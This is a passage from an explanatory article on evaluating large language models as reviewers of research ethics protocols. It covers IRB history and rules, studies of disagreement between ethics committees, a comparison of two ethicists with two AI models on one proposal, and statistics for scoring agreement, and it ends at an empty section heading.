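# Testing language models as judges of research ethics protocols

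## What an ethics committee decides and what a language model is asked to do

In research ethics review, a committee examines a planned study on people before it begins. The committee reads the protocol, which sets out the study's aims, methods, participants, risks and safeguards. It also reads the consent form and any recruitment material, then decides whether the study may go ahead. Such a committee is called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States and a research ethics committee in many other countries. Since 2023, researchers have given the same documents to large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, and compared the output with guidelines, experts' lists of problems or reviews by human committees.

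### Why review exists and what a committee must establish

The rules of review grew out of abuses. After the Second World War, physicians and scientists were tried for experimenting on concentration camp prisoners. *The Nuremberg Code* came from those trials, and its first sentence calls voluntary consent "absolutely essential". In the United States the best-known case is the Public Health Service's syphilis study at Tuskegee, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) describes in *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*. The study initially involved 600 Black men, 399 of them with syphilis. The researchers did not obtain informed consent, said they were treating the men for "bad blood", and did not offer them penicillin even after it had become the treatment of choice in the 1940s. The Associated Press broke the story in 1972, and two years later a federal law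 set up a national commission to identify the ethical principles of research on people. Its 1979 Belmont Report, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes as *Read the Belmont Report*, names three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. Beneficence means avoiding harm and securing as much benefit as possible. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

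These principles became a foundation of the Common Rule, the regulation that governs research on people with US federal support. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the rule dates from 1991, and the version now in force took effect for most purposes in January 2019. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) contains the full text. Under section 46.111 a committee may approve a study only if all of the following hold:

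- The study keeps risks to a minimum, through sound design and, where possible, through procedures that participants would undergo anyway.
- The remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits for participants and the importance of the knowledge.
- The selection of participants is fair.
- The researchers will seek informed consent from each participant or from a legally authorized representative.
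- They will document that consent, unless the committee waives the requirement.
- Where appropriate, they will monitor the data to keep participants safe.
- Where appropriate, they will protect privacy and keep data confidential.
- Extra safeguards protect vulnerable participants, such as children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making capacity and people at an economic or educational disadvantage.

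Any careful reader can see whether the researchers plan to document consent, but whether a risk is "reasonable" depends on how the reader weighs it. Under the regulation, a committee should consider only the risks and benefits of the research itself, not those of treatment that participants would receive anyway. It should also ignore the long-range effects of applying the findings, for example on public policy. A model's objection to a study's political consequences therefore falls outside the committee's remit, even if it sounds sensible.

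Committees elsewhere use similar criteria. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, which guides committees in many countries, also covers consent, the balance of risk and benefit, and vulnerable groups. The Belmont commission described the Nuremberg Code as the prototype of many later codes.

### One application on its way through the system

In an invented study, the dementia trial, a university hospital with federal funding wants to test a new tablet in 200 people aged 60 to 85 who have early dementia. Researchers randomly assign each participant to take either the tablet or a placebo, an inactive copy, every day for 18 months. All participants stop their current dementia medicine for that time. They also undergo two lumbar punctures, in which a doctor draws spinal fluid through a needle in the lower back. In an earlier study, 5 of 80 people on the tablet showed signs of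 liver damage. Patients' own doctors at a memory clinic recruit them, and each participant signs the consent form once, at the start.

The consent form mentions one lumbar puncture where the protocol has two. It presents the tablet as a treatment that slows memory loss, which no study has yet shown, and it omits care and compensation after an injury. Neither document covers participants who lose the ability to decide for themselves during the 18 months.

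The application goes first to the committee's office, where staff check that it is complete. Many applications are poorly prepared. *Chat-IRB?* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025), an essay proposing language models for this work, lists missing documents and details, discrepancies, and heavy jargon in material meant for participants. An attentive administrator might catch the mismatch over lumbar punctures at this stage and send the application back.

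The next decision is how much review the study needs. Some research is exempt from most of the Common Rule, including much research on ordinary teaching methods and many surveys that record no identities. HHS is considering broader exemptions for certain low-risk research, according to its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*. Expedited review is for research that appears on a federal list and involves no more than minimal risk, meaning harm or discomfort no greater than people meet in daily life or in routine examinations. The chair or one or more experienced members can carry it out without the full committee. The dementia trial involves an unproven drug and needles in the spine, so it exceeds minimal risk and goes to full review.

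Full review takes place at a meeting. The committee must have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no tie to the institution. A majority of members must attend, including a non-scientist, and a majority of those present must vote to approve. Members with a conflict of interest may provide information but may not otherwise take part. The committee can also invite outside specialists, for instance in dementia care, but they do not vote.

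Much of the discussion of this trial would concern capacity, a person's ability to understand a choice and make it. According to the University of California, San Francisco's *Enrolling Individuals With Cognitive Impairments and Assessing Decisional Capacity*, capacity depends on the study and the situation, so someone may be able to consent to a low-risk study in ordinary circumstances but not to a high-risk one under stress. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Research Involving Adults with Impaired Decision-Making Capacity* permits enrollment only if the researchers justify including such adults, assess and document their capacity, and arrange for a surrogate's permission when a participant cannot consent. A single signature at the start of an 18-month trial in a worsening disease falls well short of these requirements.

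The committee can approve the study, require modifications before approval, or refuse. The procedure steers applications toward modification. Expedited reviewers cannot refuse a study, so they must send one that looks unacceptable to a full meeting. A committee that refuses must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. Requests for changes and the replies to them take up much of the process, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues list slow answers to committees' queries and unclear explanations of required modifications among the causes of delay.

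A committee therefore usually has to send more than a yes or no, and the useful part of its review is the list of requests to the researchers. For the dementia trial, it would probably write a letter asking them to correct the number of lumbar punctures, remove the claim of benefit and add a statement on injuries. It might also ask them to justify stopping the patients' current medicine, plan repeated checks of capacity, and have someone other than the patient's own doctor seek consent.

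### Language models, prompts, retrieval and fine-tuning

A large language model is a program trained on a huge body of text to predict the next token, which is a short word or part of a word. It produces answers by predicting one token after another, and the same model can summarize a protocol, answer questions about it or draft a letter to the applicant. Newer "reasoning" models generate intermediate steps before the answer, which tends to help with hard tasks. Because training rewards plausible text, a model can also hallucinate, meaning it produces a fluent statement with no basis in fact. In ethics review, it could state that the dementia trial has a safety board when the protocol never mentions one.

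Researchers adapt models to ethics review in several ways, the simplest of which is prompting. A prompt is the text the model receives, which consists of instructions and usually the document to be reviewed. A zero-shot prompt gives instructions without worked examples. The wording and order of a prompt affect the output. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan, in *Can artificial intelligence serve as an ethical decision-maker within committees?*, describe an early study in which multiple prompts led to better output on the risks to participants, the ways to reduce them and the suitability of a placebo group. A weak result may therefore be due to the prompt as much as to the model.

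Retrieval adds a search step. Software converts each passage in a library of documents, such as regulations and hospital policies, into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the passage's content. It converts each question the same way, finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's, and adds those passages to the prompt. For the dementia trial, it could supply the hospital's policy on impaired capacity, which may not have been in the model's training data. If the search misses that policy, the model answers without it.

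Developers fine-tune a model by continuing its training on a smaller, specialized dataset, which adjusts some of its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose fine-tuning a model on a committee's own past applications and decisions. Such a model would probably agree with that committee more often, including where the committee had been wrong, so greater agreement after fine-tuning is weak evidence of better ethical review.

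### Four jobs

"Reviewing a protocol" covers at least four jobs, and studies often run them together.

Extracting facts means reporting what a document states, such as the number of participants, the number of lumbar punctures, and the length of the trial. Comparing these facts across documents goes slightly further, and is enough to reveal the mismatch between the dementia trial's protocol and its consent form.

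Checking against rules means comparing the document with a list of requirements. The Code of Federal Regulations lists nine basic elements of consent information. One of them, for research above minimal risk, is an explanation of any compensation and medical treatment available after an injury. The dementia trial's form lacks this explanation. Even this check requires judgment, because someone must first decide whether the study exceeds minimal risk. Other requirements are even looser. For example, the form must begin with the key information, presented in a way that helps people understand why they might or might not want to take part, and a word search cannot establish whether it does.

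Reviewers have to look for ethical issues where the rules give little guidance. An advisory committee to HHS (2009) called the regulations and related guidance "all but silent" on people with impaired capacity to consent. It added that a representative's consent may not be ethically equivalent to the person's own. The Common Rule requires additional safeguards but does not describe them. To see that the dementia trial needs a plan for participants whose condition worsens, a reviewer has to think about what 18 months of the disease will do. The Belmont commission warned that rules are often inadequate for complex situations and sometimes conflict, and it conceded that its own principles cannot always settle a particular problem "beyond dispute".

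Recommending a decision means weighing everything and choosing among approval, required changes and refusal. This job is the closest to what a committee has legal authority to do, but its output carries the least information. Two reviewers can both recommend changes to the dementia trial, one because of the lumbar punctures and the other because of the injury statement, and share no concerns. Where most applications end in required changes, a program that always recommended changes would look accurate.

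These jobs are easy to confuse. The preliminary report that Porsdam Mann and colleagues want from a model would combine a summary of the study, the relevant guidelines and ethical considerations, and a tentative assessment of risk and benefit. The title of Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan's article asks about an ethical "decision-maker", but the results they describe concern errors in parts of a protocol and the identification of risks. Those results support their modest conclusion that models can help to pre-screen proposals, but don't establish whether a model would reach the right decision on a whole application.

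### The parts of a test

Any test of a model on this work has five parts: the document the model receives, the question, the output, the reference standard (the judgment against which researchers score the output) and the score. The table below shows how these could look for the dementia trial, with the full application as the document in every row.

| Job | Question | Output | Reference standard | Score |
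|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts | How many lumbar punctures does the protocol include? | A number | The protocol | Share of facts correct |
| Checking against rules | Which required elements does the consent form lack? | A completed checklist | A trained reader's checklist | Share of items on which the two match |
| Finding ethical issues | What concerns does this application raise? | A list of issues | An expert list or a committee's letter | Share of reference issues found; share of the model's issues that the reference confirms |
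| Recommending a decision | Approve, require changes or refuse? | One of three answers | The committee's decision | Agreement beyond chance |

Changing any part of the task can change the result. If the researchers replace the application with a one-page summary, whoever writes the summary does much of the reviewer's work by picking out the facts that matter. Asking whether the plan for loss of capacity is adequate directs the model to a gap that it would have to find for itself if the question were open.

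The reference standard also needs scrutiny, because a committee's minutes and its letter to the applicant contain different information. The Common Rule requires the minutes to record the vote, the basis for any required changes and a summary of disputed issues. The letter gives the applicant the decision and any required changes. If committee members worried about the liver findings but were satisfied after hearing from a specialist, the worry would appear in the minutes, if anywhere. A model that raised it would lose marks in a test scored against the letter. Minutes would make a fuller standard, but committees only have to keep them for federal inspection and the rule does not require them to publish.

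## How far expert reviewers agree with one another

Two ethics committees that read the same application may decide differently. This makes it hard to test a model, because scoring its answers requires a right answer to compare them with. Suppose a model recommends approving the dementia trial after changes. If one committee would ask for changes and another would refuse the trial, whether the model is marked right depends on which committee's decision is used as the answer.

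Researchers were measuring this kind of disagreement decades before language models existed, often by sending one protocol to many committees.

### One protocol, many committees

In a study published in 1982, Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz submitted the same three protocols to 32 review boards at major universities with medical colleges, and 22 took part. Each protocol had serious ethical problems, flaws in its scientific design and an incomplete consent form. According to a National Research Council summary, *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, the boards' judgments varied and a substantial number approved the flawed designs. The boards objected fairly consistently to the consent forms but did not consistently identify the same deficiencies.

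English committees provide more detailed evidence. The Health Research Authority, which coordinated 67 of them in 2017, runs exercises called Shared Ethical Debate, in which it sends a real, previously reviewed application to around twenty committees and compares their minutes. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analyzed two of these exercises. In one, 15 committees reviewed a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary tract infections. Nine gave a provisional opinion, meaning they wanted changes or answers first, and six gave an unfavorable one. The minutes did not make clear why some committees refused the study while others asked for changes. In the other exercise, 20 committees reviewed a study of "safer sleep boxes" for newborns who sleep beside a parent. Fifteen gave a provisional opinion, and five gave an unfavorable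 one, either on safety grounds or because the study included vulnerable mothers.

The committees' reasons varied far more than their decisions. They made 315 comments on the herbal medicine trial, which Trace and Kolstoe grouped into 130 themes. Only eight of those themes came up in more than half of the committees. On average, themes shared by more than half of the committees made up 23% of a committee's themes for the herbal medicine trial and 35% for the sleep boxes.

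This share is close to precision in a test of a model, which is the share of the model's issues that the reference confirms. The paper's counts also give something close to recall, the share of reference issues that a reviewer finds. On the herbal medicine trial, the average committee raised five of the eight majority themes, or 63 percent. A model that missed three of the eight and mostly listed points that few committees had raised would therefore have performed about as well as an ordinary English committee. The comparison is rough because Trace and Kolstoe counted neutral and positive comments as well as objections, and many of the rarer themes were small corrections to the information sheet. Each committee also helped to define the majority it was measured against, an advantage that a model would not have.

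Committees in these exercises knew that they were taking part, and they could not question the researchers. A third case in the same paper is closer to ordinary review. A team planning a trial of withholding feeds from preterm infants around blood transfusions submitted its application to 12 committees without telling them about the comparison. A researcher attended six of the meetings and was available by phone for the rest. One committee approved the trial outright, one refused it, and ten asked for written responses, after which eight approved and two refused. All three refusals concerned opt-out consent, under which infants would enter the trial by default. Talking to the researchers resolved most of the objections, but not the disagreement over principle. A model that receives only the documents cannot talk to the researchers, so it may raise some objections that they could easily answer.

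Australian committees differed even more widely. McWhirter, Eckstein and Warren (2025), in *HREC Decision-Making and Data Sharing in Clinical Research*, invited 188 committees to review a mock application for individual participants' data from a 2018 clinical trial, and 18 returned records of their deliberations. In one version of the application, participants had given broad consent to future use of their data, while in the other, the original study had not addressed future use.

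| Version of the application | Approved | Required revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad consent to future use | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Silent on future use | 0 | 10 | 2 |

Six committees are too few to estimate how often Australian committees would refuse such a request, and the 18 were volunteers. Still, a model reviewing the broad-consent version would have matched exactly two committees whichever of the three answers it gave.

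Committees can also disagree about how much review a study needs. Taljaard, Brehaut and colleagues (2014), in *Variability in research ethics review of cluster randomized trials*, surveyed committee chairs in Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom about trials that randomize whole groups, such as towns or medical practices. Of 542 eligible chairs, 189 responded. They read three scenarios and chose full review, expedited review or no review for each. For an advertising campaign to promote bowel cancer screening, 55 percent of Canadian chairs, 57 percent of British chairs and 42 percent of American chairs chose full review. The split was similar for a program to discourage doctors from ordering unnecessary X-rays. National rules cannot explain this much disagreement within one country. One American chair wanted full board review of the advertising trial because residents would not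 individually consent to it, while another regarded it as an exempt survey.

Chairs agreed much more on the third scenario, in which researchers would give mosquito nets to some Cambodian villages and not others, with 86 percent choosing full review. Of the three scenarios, it most resembled an ordinary clinical trial. Agreement can be complete when a study is routine. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, all 14 hospital sites in an improvement study obtained approval without revisions to the protocol or consent form, and 13 of them had conducted their own review. Agreement among reviewers therefore depends heavily on the protocol, and a test built from easy applications will make both committees and models look more reliable than one built from contested applications.

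### Which disagreements are mistakes

Some of this variation is defensible. A hospital with a liver clinic could reasonably accept safety monitoring for the dementia trial that a small memory clinic could not provide. In *Same Data, Different Decisions*, an article from the Australian Research Data Commons (ARDC), Vanessa Warren, who worked on the Australian exercise, argues that committees should consider their local and cultural context but share an understanding of the law and the national guidelines. *Should research ethics committees be told how to think?*, an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, goes further and questions whether consistent ethical decisions are desirable or even feasible. The dispute over opt-out consent supports that doubt, because committees that had read the same documents and heard from the same team still disagreed about whether a trial may enroll infants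 by default, and no further fact about the trial would have settled it.

Other disagreements look more like errors. The Australian application asked for detailed information about the parents of very preterm infants, including their health, finances and psychological wellbeing. In *Data Sharing for Secondary Research in Australia*, McWhirter and Eckstein report that one committee thought the Privacy Act did not apply because the data were de-identified. Another saw a clear risk that someone could recognize a family, since so few babies are born that early in Australia. Whether the remaining details could identify a family is largely a factual question, and at least one of these committees probably got it wrong. A third committee wrote that it does not approve data requests from outside the department. McWhirter and Eckstein list three signs of an unreasonable decision: the committee strays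 outside its remit, fails to assess the proposal against the relevant laws or guidelines, or lacks the appropriate expertise. A blanket refusal to share data with outsiders seems to show at least the second sign.

Many cases fall in between, because the rule is vague. Australian guidelines allow researchers to reuse data without consent if, among other things, contacting participants again would be impracticable. Lisa Eckstein told the ARDC that nobody knows whether committees take "impracticable" to mean impossible, expensive or merely burdensome. Two committees could apply different thresholds without either misreading the text.

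Reviewers even disagree about what a board is responsible for. After Goldman and Katz published their results, the chair of one participating board objected that judging scientific design was not a board's responsibility. On that view, a board that did not raise a design flaw had made no mistake. The current Common Rule only partly supports this view, because it does require sound design, though as a means of keeping risks low.

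Tests of models therefore need to score different issues differently. A model that misses the second lumbar puncture in the dementia trial has made an error, whatever any committee thought. But if three of five committees would accept a risk and the other two supplied the reference answer, marking a model wrong for accepting that risk would measure little except the choice of committee.

### Two ethicists, two models and one proposal

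Walsh and Mustafaraj (2025), in *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses*, gave one proposal to two human experts and two language models. The proposal, about 1,700 words long, came from a research group led by one of the paper's three authors. The group wanted to study "Sephora Kids", minors who promote beauty products online. It would scrape videos and metadata from YouTube and TikTok, transcribe the speech, and use topic modeling and ChatGPT to trace how the language of beauty had changed since 2020. The researchers planned to collect no personal identifiers beyond public usernames and to de-identify the data before analysis. Their institution's board had already approved the study as exempt.

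One ethicist had more than ten years' experience in clinical trial ethics, and the other was a philosophy professor with more than five years on ethics committees. Both followed written instructions to identify the main ethical issues, assess how well the proposal handled them and suggest improvements, in 500 to 1,000 words and without outside sources. Hey and colleagues gave nearly the same instructions to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet through their free web versions, running each model five times. Two of the researchers then sorted the issues in all twelve reports into categories and settled their differences by discussion.

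The first ethicist raised five issues and the second raised ten. They shared three: bias in the data, privacy, and the vulnerability of the children. The first ethicist alone asked whether the methods suited the research question, and whether the study involved human subjects at all. The second alone raised seven issues:

- bias in the selection of subjects
- harm to the community
- the justification for going without consent
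- transparency about methods
- harm to the research team
- compliance with the platforms' policies
- the environmental cost of AI

One ethicist raised five issues and the other raised ten, with three in common. That makes twelve distinct issues, which matches the paper's table, although its text gives the total as eleven. The ethicists therefore agreed on a quarter of the issues that either of them raised.

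All ten model reports included the three shared issues and the lack of consent. The other issues varied between reports. Bias in the selection of subjects appeared in every GPT-4o report and no Claude report. Harm to the community appeared in all five Claude reports and three GPT-4o reports. None of the ten reports discussed the environmental impact or whether the study involved human subjects.

The paper doesn't give a recall score, but its counts are enough to calculate one for each possible reference list. The last column of the table below gives precision.

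| Reference list | Issues on the list | Average found by one run | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues both ethicists raised | 3 | 3.0 | 100% | 39% |
| First ethicist's issues | 5 | 3.2 | 64% | 42% |
| Second ethicist's issues | 10 | 5.9 | 59% | 78% |
| Issues either ethicist raised | 12 | 6.1 | 51% | 80% |

The same ten reports score from 51 to 100 percent on recall and from 39 to 80 percent on precision, depending on which list of human issues they are compared with. A short list of agreed issues is easy to cover, but every other issue in a report counts as a false alarm. A long pooled list is harder to cover but produces fewer false alarms. The ten reports together contain 10 of the 12 human issues, but a typical single report contains only about half of the 12, so a researcher who runs a model once should expect the lower figure.

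The precision figures depend on which of two conflicting sets of counts in the paper is correct. According to the text, three GPT-4o reports and four Claude reports discussed a plan for disseminating the findings. The table gives five and zero for the same issue, with a total of six. Only the text's counts reproduce the paper's stated average of 7.6 issues per report for each model. The table's figures also match the row above, so they are probably a copying error. Neither ethicist raised dissemination, so the conflict does not affect the recall figures.

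By the same measure, the models matched each ethicist at least as well as the ethicists matched each other. The first ethicist found 3 of the second's 10 issues (30 percent), while an average model run found 59 percent of them. The second found 3 of the first's 5 issues (60 percent), compared with 64 percent for the models.

That result is less impressive than it sounds because the instructions suggested seven common categories to consider, including consent, privacy, vulnerable populations and scientific validity, and all four issues that appeared in every model report fit one of them. The two issues that human reviewers raised and every model report missed were not on the list. The coding also recorded only whether a report raised an issue, so a perceptive remark about children's privacy counted the same as a routine one. Hey and colleagues conclude that the models' reports approximated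 the quality and structure of expert review, but their counts show only that the topics overlapped on a single proposal.

The ethicists' lists are also an imperfect standard. With a limit of 1,000 words, an ethicist may have left out data security without thinking it unimportant, yet the calculation counts a model's mention of it as a false alarm. Only one ethicist raised the question closest to the board's own decision, whether the study involved human subjects, and it appeared in none of the ten model reports.

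### What could serve as the right answer

Past committee decisions are the most obvious reference, because they come from the bodies with authority to decide and institutions already hold them in large numbers. They can show whether a model would agree with a particular committee, but not whether that committee was right. In the 1990s, the US Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments had pairs of reviewers re-examine 125 approved and federally funded protocols. *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* reports that the reviewers rated the protocols from 1 for no ethical concerns to 5 for serious ones, and gave 14 percent a 4 or 5. The problems included consent forms that suggested an unlikely benefit from experimental drugs, and the handling of people with limited capacity to decide. A model that objected to those studies would have scored lower against the original approvals. However,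 the reviewers worked from documents and may have missed explanations that the original boards had heard.

The changes that committees request are also an unreliable standard. A 1970s survey of boards at 61 institutions, described in the same summary, found that boards often modified consent forms, but that the modified forms were on average no more readable or complete than the originals. A model could therefore reproduce such requests perfectly without making the forms more readable or complete.

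A panel of experts can go beyond the official record, explain its reasons and mark where its members differ. Its answer still depends on who sits on it and how the researchers combine their views, as the ethicists' lists show. A majority vote does not solve this. In the survey by Taljaard and colleagues, 70 percent of chairs said that the residents of cities receiving the advertising campaign were not all research subjects. The Ottawa Statement, the first comprehensive ethics guidelines for such trials, appeared the following year. It counts anyone whom a study intervention directly targets as a participant, so the majority was wrong by its definition.

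Written rules give firmer answers where they are specific. For example, two trained readers should usually agree on whether a consent form explains compensation for injury. Rules are a weaker standard for the harder parts of review, where their wording is often loose. They also differ between countries and may not yet exist for a new kind of study. Only eight of the chairs in the survey knew of any guidelines for trials that randomize groups.

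Researchers can instead plant flaws in a protocol, for example by deleting the plan for participants who lose capacity. They then know at least one flaw that a good reviewer should find, and they can give the same document to humans and models. Goldman and Katz's study suggests that the human comparison is essential, since many boards approved designs with serious flaws. This method measures recall well but precision poorly, because a reviewer who objects to something other than the planted flaw may still be correct. It also favors flaws that are easy to create, such as a missing paragraph. Writing a protocol for a trial whose risks are slightly too high for its benefits is harder, because it requires the same contested judgment that the test was meant to avoid.

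Later harm to participants seems the most direct standard, since preventing it is a large part of why committees exist, but it is also the hardest to use. Serious harm is rare. If a treatment seriously injures one participant in 1,000, a trial of 200 people has about an 82 percent chance of finishing without such an injury. Refused studies never produce outcomes, so nobody can check whether the refusals were necessary. An injury may also result from bad luck or careless conduct in a study that deserved approval, and researchers can wrong people without injuring them, for instance by enrolling someone who does not understand the study. None of the comparisons between committees described above followed participants afterward. In the 1970s survey, between 96 and 99 percent of each group, board members and researchers, said that review had protected people at least to some extent, but these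 answers were opinions rather than a count of harms prevented.

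## How to measure agreement between a model and a committee

The simplest way to score a model against past decisions is to count how often the two agree, but this can be badly misleading. Suppose a committee approved 90 of 100 applications and refused 10. Model A approves all 100. Model B flags 15 for refusal, 6 of which the committee refused and 9 of which it approved. Model A scores higher, agreeing with the committee on 90 applications to Model B's 87, even though it misses every application the committee refused.

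Model A agrees with the committee on 90 of 100 applications and Model B on 87, so percent agreement favors Model A. But Model A approves every application, whatever it contains, and so misses all ten studies that the committee stopped. Model B would have flagged six of those ten, along with nine unnecessary queries, and most committees would find it more useful.

### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

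kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement depends on how often each rater gives each answer. The committee approves 90 percent of applications and Model A approves all of them, so if they decided independently, their expected agreement would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90. Model A's kappa is therefore 0. Model B approves 85 percent, which gives an expected agreement of 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78 and a kappa of 0.09 / 0.22, or about 0.41. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

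Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If Model B kept the same error rates on a set with 50 refusals and 50 approvals, its agreement would fall to 75 percent, but its kappa would rise to 0.50. For this reason, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn against comparing kappa values between studies. The usual verbal labels for kappa don't help much. A kappa of 0.41 barely counts as "moderate" on a popular scale, but James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, notes that not all researchers accept the scale's thresholds, and the label doesn't show that Model B missed four refusals.

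Real committees can also require changes. With three outcomes, ordinary kappa treats every mismatch alike, whereas weighted kappa penalizes distant answers more than neighboring ones:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

Weighted kappa commonly sets the penalty at 0 for a match, 0.5 for neighboring outcomes and 1 for approval against refusal. Suppose a committee approves 20 applications, requires changes to 70 and refuses 10. Models C and D each match it on 90 applications and give each answer as often as the committee does, so both have an ordinary kappa of 0.78. Model C confuses required changes with refusal in all ten of its errors. Model D approves five studies the committee refused and refuses five that the committee approved. Their weighted kappas differ, at 0.80 for Model C and 0.60 for Model D.

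However, the penalties are a choice, and few committees would accept either of the assumptions behind these ones. The scheme treats the step from approval to required changes as equal to the step from required changes to refusal, and it penalizes an unwarranted refusal as much as an unwarranted approval.

### When one answer dominates

Raters can agree on nearly everything and still have a low kappa if almost all cases belong to one category. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* discusses this well-known problem as a paradox. Gwet's AC1, a popular alternative, has the same form as kappa but a different term for expected agreement. For two possible answers, that term is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of refusals across the two raters. Model A and the committee refuse 5 percent on average, so the term is 0.095 and AC1 is 0.89. AC1 is 0.83 for Model B, so Model A, which approves everything,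 again scores higher.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, explain why AC1 can be high when kappa is low. If both raters give positive ratings at the same rate, AC1 subtracts the rate at which they would disagree by chance, which shrinks as one answer comes to dominate. In their example, two raters each give a positive rating to 90 percent of cases and agree on 80 percent, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

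Many researchers nevertheless prefer AC1 for lopsided data. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of harms from AI, reports a kappa of 0.000 for sets in which one annotator gave the dominant answer every time, and treats AC1 as the better evidence of reliability. This preference may be reasonable if the dominant answer is nearly always right and the rare one matters little. But in ethics review the rare answer is often the reason for running the test, and a kappa of zero describes Model A correctly.

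The choice of agreement statistic can matter a lot, as a large study of AI peer review shows. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had pairs of scientists judge whether 908 criticisms of research papers were correct. The scientists agreed on 85.8 percent, with a kappa of 0.28 and an AC1 of 0.82. If both members of a pair rejected criticisms at about the same rate, those figures imply that each rejected about 11 percent and that both rejected the same criticism only about 4 percent of the time. The pairs therefore agreed well on which criticisms were correct but poorly on which were incorrect.

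Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can handle any number of raters and missing ratings, so it suits a study in which five committees have each reviewed only some of the applications. With two raters and complete data, its value is close to that of kappa. Like kappa, it can be low even when raters agree on most applications, if one answer is much more common than the others.

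Another approach is to score refusals and approvals separately. Sensitivity is the share of refused applications that the model flags, and specificity is the share of approved ones that it does not flag. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, and it does not shift with the proportion of refusals in the test. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two automated judges of safety violations, tested on 1,000 cases, 8.3 percent of them violations. The first judge caught 76 percent of the violations and the second caught 57 percent. The second had higher plain accuracy, at 90 percent compared with 85 percent, but lower balanced accuracy, at 0.75 compared with 0.81.

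| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applications flagged | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Approved applications flagged | 0 of 90 | 9 of 90 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 87% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.41 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.05 | 0.41 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Researchers could publish only the most flattering of the many available measures. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, recommend choosing the main measure in advance and reporting at least one other. The raw counts in the first two rows are even more useful, because a reader can calculate everything else from them.

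### How little ten refusals can show

Model B caught 6 of 10 refusals, or 60 percent. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 31 to 83 percent, so the model could plausibly miss anywhere from a sixth to two thirds of the studies a committee would refuse. The 90 approvals do not narrow this interval. If the model caught 60 of 100 refusals, the interval would shrink to about 50 to 69 percent, but a committee that refuses one application in ten would have to review 1,000 applications to produce 100 refusals. Researchers can include extra refused applications instead, provided they do not present the resulting agreement or precision as what a committee would see in ordinary use.

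These intervals use Wilson's method, which both *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommend for small tests with yes-or-no results. The more familiar normal approximation can fail badly. For Model A, which caught none of the ten refusals, it gives an interval from 0 to 0 percent, but ten cases are too few to show that the model could never catch one. Wilson's interval runs from 0 to 28 percent.

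### Scoring a list of issues

As in the comparison with the two ethicists, the basic measures for a list of concerns are recall and precision. F1 combines them in one number and is low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 can also hide the difference that matters most, which is how many refusals each model misses. On the committee's 100 decisions, a model that caught 9 of the 10 refusals with 19 false alarms would have an F1 of 0.47, and so would a model that caught 4 refusals with 3 false alarms. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) reports the number of misses separately for this reason.

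Percent agreement on a checklist of possible issues can also mislead, because it counts the issues that neither reviewer ticked. Suppose two reviewers each tick 4 issues on a list of 40 and have none in common. They still agree on the 32 boxes they both left empty, or 80 percent. Adding 60 irrelevant issues that neither ticks would raise their agreement to 92 percent. Menzner and Leidner point out that shared blanks can be informative, as when engineers inspect an aircraft for defects and need to confirm that each one is absent. The same is true of a checklist of required consent elements. For an open search for ethical problems, recall and precision are safer because they ignore shared blanks.

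Recall gives minor and serious issues equal weight, so severity needs a separate measure. Suppose the committee considers two of the six requests in its letter on the dementia trial serious enough to block approval, the ones on stopping the current medicine and on repeated capacity checks. The scorers give those two a weight of 5 and the other four a weight of 1. A report that contains only the four lighter issues has a recall of 67 percent but a weighted recall of 4/14, or 29 percent. A report that contains the two serious issues and one lighter issue, the claim of benefit, has a recall of 50 percent and a weighted recall of 11/14, or 79 percent.

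The weights should come from the reference, since a model could otherwise raise its score by calling everything serious. Jin (2026), in *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, tested four AI systems for reviewing papers, in six configurations, on 48 conference submissions. One configuration found 68 percent of the concerns that had decided the rejected papers, compared with 44 percent of all concerns on those papers. However, its own severity ratings barely differed between rejected and accepted papers. It treated 52 percent of its concerns as decisive on rejected papers and 49 percent on accepted ones, where the conference had found nothing decisive. An ethics committee would learn little from a model that rated its concerns as equally serious for safe and dangerous studies.

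### When two issues match

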